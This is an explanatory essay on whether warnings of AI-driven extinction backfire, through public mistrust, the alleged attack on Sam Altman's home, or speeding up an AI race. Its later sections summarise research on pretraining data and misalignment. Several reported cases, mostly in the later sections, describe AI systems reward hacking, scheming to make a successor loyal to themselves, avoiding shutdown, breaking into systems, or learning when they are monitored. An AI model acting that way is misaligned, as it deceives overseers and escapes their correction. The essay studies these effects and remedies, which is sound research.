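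LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested adding probabilities to forecasts as a possible remedy. Participants had to decide each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. They followed the advice less when it had given many false alarms, though a small improvement in its record made little difference. Adding the probability of freezing made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

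If ten independent warnings each correctly give a 10% chance of disaster, on average nine of the disasters won't happen. People who heard only that each disaster "could" happen will remember nine false alarms, but those who heard the 10% figure have no reason to lose trust.

Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings about AI, because residents hear many tornado warnings a year and know by morning whether each was right. Warnings of extinction seldom have a date. The warning about GPT-2 is still the closest example of a completed false alarm, though Coxon's phrase about the end of the decade will also give critics a date to check.

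### Tests on AI warnings, and distress

Field's small reading test and Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments come closest to testing the wording of AI warnings. In Field's test, sober and vivid texts had about the same effect. But neither study was designed to compare warnings that give people something they can do with warnings that don't, and fear-appeal research suggests this difference matters most.

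There is also little good evidence on how much distress the warnings cause. Some Americans tell pollsters that AI scares them, but that doesn't mean they lose sleep over it. Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence*, surveyed 300 people and reported that 96% expressed a fear of death in connection with AI. A figure that high suggests the questions recorded ordinary unease, or a tendency to agree with survey statements.

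Researchers have measured the effects of climate anxiety much better than those of anxiety about AI. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and more than 45% said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. The survey can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of fires and floods, but it makes harm to some young people from talk of extinction by AI plausible. Whether that harm is worth accepting depends on how real the danger is and whether the frightened people can do anything about it.

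### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that at about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive. It started a fire on top of the driveway gate but injured nobody. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters. According to the US Department of Justice's *Texas man faces multiple federal charges*, he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

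His alleged writings leave little doubt that he feared extinction. Police found him with kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which argued against AI and in favour of killing. It also listed what appeared to be the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he wrote of "our impending extinction", and The Next Web (2026) found the same fear in posts he had published online since January.

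The suspect's lawyers say he was suffering from acute psychosis. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that he began seeing a psychiatrist in February and that, before his health declined, he attended a community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record. The prosecutor answered that the suspect had spent weeks planning to rent a car, get a gun and drive to California. Both accounts could be true, since a person with psychosis can still plan. The judge accepted that the suspect might be seriously ill but kept him in custody to protect the public.

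Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges that include two counts of attempted murder, and he also faces federal charges. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In June, police thought he might have had help and were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

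Some commentators called him an activist for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all other violence. It said he had joined the group's public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. None of the messages openly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. A moderator began deleting his messages after the attack, then stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Stop AI, a separate group, also condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack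 "despicable and utterly indefensible".

### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

Critics who think frightening messages can lead to violence have a fairly simple argument. To someone who believes that a few people with known addresses are about to kill everyone, and that lawful protest has failed, attacking them can look like defending others. Nearly everyone who believes the warnings rejects that conclusion, for good practical reasons as well as moral ones. Killing one executive wouldn't stop his company or its rivals, and it would discredit the people who want AI regulated. But a message that reaches a hundred million people will reach some who are too ill or desperate to weigh those reasons.

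The usual reply is that people should not withhold a true warning just because somebody might misuse it. A doctor who finds poison in the water supply has to tell the town, even if an angry resident might then attack the manager of the waterworks. This is right, but only for warnings that are true or at least well supported. If the chance of extinction is negligible, the warnings put people at risk for nothing. Critics and campaigners who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how much risk of violence is acceptable.

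The reply doesn't excuse every way of phrasing a warning. A speaker can give a high probability of extinction without calling particular people murderers, and can add that violence is wrong and would not help. Sceptics have the same responsibility. Only five months after the attack, Cal Newport published a piece whose title accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people.

PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely. It says that without organised protest there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. This argument fits the standard account of fear, since a campaign gives frightened people something to do. Moreno-Gama's case is a poor test of the argument. He had access to a peaceful group for two years, which counts against it, but he took no part in the group's campaigns.

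One case can't show whether warnings of extinction cause violence, because nobody can know what the man would have done without them, or whether a person in his condition would have fixed on some other fear. Tens of millions of Americans think AI is likely to cause human extinction and have attacked nobody, so the belief alone is a very poor predictor of violence. People can also turn violent over AI for other reasons. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reports that somebody fired 13 bullets through the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson after he had supported a data centre. To find out whether the warnings contribute to violence, researchers would need to count threats and attacks over several years and check whether they increase after warnings become more common, while accounting for anger about jobs and electricity.

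### How to word a warning

Readers understand a probability better when it is given as a number. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what phrases such as "very likely" meant in climate reports. Readers tended to choose values closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and printing the numbers beside the words reduced the error. "Could" is even vaguer, because it fits a chance of one in a million as well as one in two. A probability also needs a time span, since 10% within ten years and 10% within a thousand years are very different claims, and a statement of its conditions, such as whether it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence.

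Admitting uncertainty seems to do little harm to trust if the speaker is precise about it. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* that giving a numerical range reduced readers' trust only slightly, while saying vaguely that a figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. Their examples were ordinary statistics such as unemployment. A range for p(doom) would be much wider and would reflect disagreement between people more than measurement error.

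Giving people a number without an action to take is probably not enough to make them act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a large 2025 comparison of ways to encourage climate action, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour. The action has to be something the reader can do now, and the message should explain how it could help.

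Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows what these changes would involve. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. A version for the general public might read:

> I think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone within the next ten years, mainly because a company may build superintelligence before anybody knows how to control it. This is my own judgement, and many serious researchers put the chance far lower. In the United States, companies can still choose whether to let the government test their most powerful models before release. Congress could require those tests. If you want that, you could write to your representative this week.

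Hubinger did not state the conditions behind his figure, so he would have to confirm or correct the reason given here. He might also prefer a different request, because tests alone may do little about superintelligence, and readers who notice this may feel as helpless as before. The first sentence puts the probability and the time span next to the frightening claim, which makes it harder for a headline writer to quote the claim without them.

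The new version is also about nine times as long as his original sentence and much duller, so fewer people would share it. That hurts a campaigner who needs attention. The longer version would help only if a larger share of its readers believed it or acted. A polling company could cheaply test whether more people act by showing each version to a thousand randomly chosen people, offering them all the same form for writing to Congress, and counting how many send it.

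## Can predictions of dangerous AI help bring it about?

Campaigners write warnings about AI for voters and legislators, but founders, investors and generals also read them, and developers train language models on them. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their savings. Predictions of dangerous AI could come true similarly if they persuade people to compete to build it, or if a model learns from them how a dangerous AI behaves. The evidence that predictions encourage competition is mostly historical, while the evidence about training comes from experiments, and either effect could be real without the other.

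### Laboratories that began with a warning

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute ran.

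Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed people who did not want Google to control AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email was private and became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is better evidence of Altman's motives than anything the company wrote for its launch.

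Anthropic began in much the same way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes its founders as researchers who left OpenAI because the pace of progress there alarmed them. In 2023 the company said it expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution but wasn't confident this would go well. It argued that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, so a laboratory that cares about safety has to build them.

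The forum thread *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* links to a February 2023 post in which Altman himself drew the connection. He wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else", and that he had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was provoking a critic, so "than anyone else" may be an exaggeration, but the details fit what he and Legg had said years earlier.

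The founders believed that AI was dangerous, that somebody would build it whatever they did, and that they would be more careful than the others. Without the belief that AI was inevitable, the danger would have been a reason to stay out or to campaign for a ban, as Yudkowsky now does. In a passage that the same thread quotes from his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that AI is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling, since each person who acts on it adds a competitor.

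### When joining the race lowers the risk

The founders' reasoning can be correct. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if a worried founder stays out, and w the chance that the founder's laboratory would be first to build superintelligence. Let b be the chance of catastrophe if it is first, and c the chance if a rival is first after the extra competition has made everyone hurry. Joining lowers the risk if

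w × b + (1 − w) × c < a

Suppose a is 20%, w is 25% and b is 10%, so the founder's risk is half what the rivals' was before. If the extra competition raises the rivals' risk to 22%, the total falls to 19%, and the founder was right to join. If it raises their risk to 24%, the total rises to 20.5%, even though the founder's laboratory is as careful as promised. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that a founder can be sincere about safety and still increase the total risk by speeding up the rivals.

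Founders are also poor judges of b, because few people start a company expecting to run it carelessly. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, and Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI. According to Jacob Coxon, staff at Anthropic still justified the race this way in 2026.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss a version of this argument for governments. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence. They also doubt that an American government would use the lead as he hoped, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about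 alignment. Even responsible governments may disagree about what is safe, and then the least cautious one decides for everyone.

### Talk of a race with China

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of an actual race. Governments can't see everything a rival is building, so if one hears another promise to win, it may prepare for the worst, and the other may then take those preparations as proof that the race is real. Both then have a reason to neglect safety, and the danger of conflict grows. Similarly, in the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and their warnings helped justify a large build-up of missiles, although the United States was ahead. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that would encourage cooperation instead.

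Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes passages in which he says the story of an American race with China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost everyone promoting this one is in the West, and many of them benefit from it through investment or lighter regulation. He thinks the real race is among companies mostly headquartered in the United States.

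An article in Transformer gives some of the evidence, though one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote it, so it isn't an independent check. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build general intelligence, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In 2017 Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

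China's public plans don't rule out a secret one. Its newest five-year plan, from March 2026, also includes exploring ways to develop general AI, which weakens the claim that only Americans are interested. But the evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim that American talk of a race went well beyond what China was visibly doing.

Evidence that the talk has created a race is harder to find. The most important policy it influenced was probably the Biden administration's October 2022 decision to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Transformer attributes this partly to a belief that the first country to build general AI would gain permanent dominance, and names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, among the officials involved. So ideas from the literature on catastrophe reached people who treated China as a rival to hold back. The American government has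 since loosened the controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it isn't racing consistently. They also think China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely accepted.

A smaller effect may already be visible. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025, during an international AI conference in Shanghai. One Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is a single remark, but Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, raises a similar concern. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises the collection's view that the accuracy of the phrase "AI arms race"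 matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling.

People who warn of extinction are responsible for only part of the talk of an AI race. The investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes AI safety rules, has called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, and Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. Neither man was worried about losing control of superintelligence. A country has a reason to race only if it expects to control what it builds, and according to the most serious warnings, it could not. But Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race as fast as possible without any selfish reason to. A government that believed the whole warning would want everyone to stop. The danger is that a government will believe AI would be powerful but ignore the warning that the winner would lose control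 of it.

### Would profit have been enough?

The usual reply is that companies would have raced anyway, for money and out of curiosity. Good evidence supports this. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu bid against one another for a start-up with no product, made up of Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. Google won with a bid of $44 million. This was more than a year before Nick Bostrom's book made superintelligence a well-known worry, and DeepMind was the only bidder whose founders had started out with such fears. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation.

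Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* attributes the later investment to large companies' existing income from cloud computing and to customer demand that exceeded supply. Hinton cited curiosity when Bostrom asked him in 2015 why he continued his research despite expecting people to misuse it, answering that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Profit and curiosity explain why somebody would have built large models, but not the timing. OpenAI measured the scaling laws and built GPT-3, and several people who led that work later founded Anthropic. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but did not release it widely until OpenAI's success forced it to hurry. Some safety research also helped the industry. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later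 used the method to make ChatGPT pleasant to talk to.

The warnings therefore probably affected who led the race and brought it forward, perhaps by a few years, but did not cause it. They also put people who worry about alignment in charge of some of the leading companies. Whether that was worth an earlier race depends on how much those people reduce the risk, which is the disputed value of b. The later warnings may have slowed development a little, since OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 and both it and Anthropic now discuss common limits.

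### From reading about AI to behaving like one

The other mechanism works through training data and doesn't depend on founders or governments. Some of the text a model learns to predict in pretraining is about AI, including novels in which a computer attacks its crew and research papers on how a model might deceive its testers. To predict such passages well, the model has to learn how AI characters usually behave.

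A model can also apply what it has learned to a different setting, which researchers call out-of-context learning. For example, a model trained on articles saying that a certain chatbot always answers in German may start to answer in German when a user tells it that it is that chatbot, even if its training data included none of the chatbot's replies.

A developer puts an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant" in front of the user's question, and the model produces whatever its training makes likely for an AI in that situation. If most of the AIs in its training text lie to avoid being shut down, lying becomes more likely. This can happen even if the model has no harmful goal, because it is continuing a familiar kind of text. Later training rewards better behaviour, but it may not completely replace the earlier pattern.

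Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put forward the hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model which learns to predict essays warning that advanced AI will have harmful aims is more likely to develop such aims itself. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on small models, and finally have a large company try the best ones.

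An earlier experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, had already provided some evidence (reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating). But researchers had mostly given finished models extra training on such documents, which is different from mixing them into a model's original training text. Turner himself still called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

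AI can also misbehave without a story to copy. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game purely by trying to raise its score, without training on any text. It found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but the agent scored higher than human players. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could similarly have learned to chase a score through reinforcement learning, so their behaviour isn't good evidence for Turner's hypothesis.

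### An experiment with four models

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material. One model learned from ordinary text. For another, they removed most text about AI, along with stories about hostile robots and other intelligent non-humans. The filter removed 9.3% of the web text, which they replaced by repeating other documents.

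The remaining two models got the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These included news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. One model's documents described AIs that did something harmful, and the other's described AIs that considered the same situations and behaved well.

To measure the result, Tice and colleagues used 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad choice. In one, an AI is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The bad choice always offers something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the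 models had learned something more general. The table shows how often each model made the bad choice before any further training.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a very large effect, including on situations they did not cover. The bad ones had a small effect on the situations they covered and none on the others. Each question had two possible answers, which the researchers presented in both orders, so a model that chose at random would have scored 50%. Even after millions of documents about harmful AI, the model on average chose the bad answer no more than half the time.

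The best evidence that existing text does harm is that the filtered model chose badly much less often than the ordinary one. But the filter removed far more than warnings, including science fiction, news about chatbots and general discussion of AI, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. A model trained on little text about AI may also fail to recognise why the bad choice would be tempting.

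### After further training

Tice and colleagues next trained all four models on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of answers, teaching them to prefer the better answer in each pair. The good documents still made a difference after this training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly in 34% of the scenarios from articles, compared with 9% for the model given good documents.

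The harm from the bad documents did not persist through the same further training. The model trained on them ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, so later training can suppress it more easily. They cite other research in which some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models. However, when they added bad documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted. They say they can't explain all of these patterns.

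A model trained on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure computer code, sometimes begins to behave badly in general, and the good documents did not prevent this.

The models were also far smaller than the ones companies sell, and they only chose between two written answers. They did not carry out long tasks, where an opportunity to cheat may come up without anyone pointing it out. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the expense, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. They also didn't use the reinforcement learning that companies now rely on. An independent team would need to repeat the experiment on larger models with that training before anyone could say that warnings make commercial AI more dangerous. For now, the experiment gives good evidence that text about AI affects how a small model answers questions about AI, but much less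 evidence that the warnings do lasting harm.

### Filtering, adding or leaving the record alone

Developers can remove the worrying text from the training data. In the experiment, this reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31% in the scenarios based on articles, before further training, and hardly affected the model's scores on general tests. But a model trained on nothing about AI would know little about the subject and might be less useful for safety research. Filters also miss some text that causes problems. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on harmless facts about somebody's tastes, such as a favourite composer. Each fact would have passed a thorough safety check, but all of them were true of Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify itself as him.

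Adding accounts of well-behaved AI worked much better, and filtering the text as well made little further difference. A model that got these accounts only in roughly the last 1% of its pretraining chose badly 15.2% of the time after further training, compared with 13.2% for one that got them throughout. A company could therefore add them to a model it has already pretrained. Doing so lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, which a company in a close race might not accept.

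Other methods fall between these two. A developer can label documents about hostile AI during training, so that the model learns their content but treats them as a separate kind of text. The developer then prompts the model for the other kind. Another method, gradient routing, confines what the model learns from certain documents to a set of parameters that the developer can later switch off. A commenter on Turner's post suggested testing both.

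Developers may be able to leave alarming predictions in the pretraining text if later training is good enough. The further training in the experiment focused on problems such as abusive language and dangerous requests, and did not target deception or the pursuit of power. A company that trained directly against those might get equally good results without changing the pretraining text. That would be the cheapest solution, but it relies on later training to correct every unwanted behavior, including any that the developer has not thought to test for.

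None of these remedies requires anyone to stop discussing the risks, because the developer changes only its own copy of the text. One author's decision not to publish would make no noticeable difference, as a commenter on Turner's post also argued. A book of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens, while the bad documents in the experiment came to about 5.5 billion, or more than 40,000 such books. Decades of novels and films about murderous computers would also remain. Worried website owners can try to block the programs that collect text for training, though this doesn't always work.

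The most helpful documents often described an AI that noticed a chance to do something harmful, thought about it and decided against it. To write such an account, someone must first work out what an AI might be tempted to do, and people who warn about AI spend much of their time on that. But a model could learn when it is being watched from detailed descriptions of how companies monitor their models, so Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter those descriptions.
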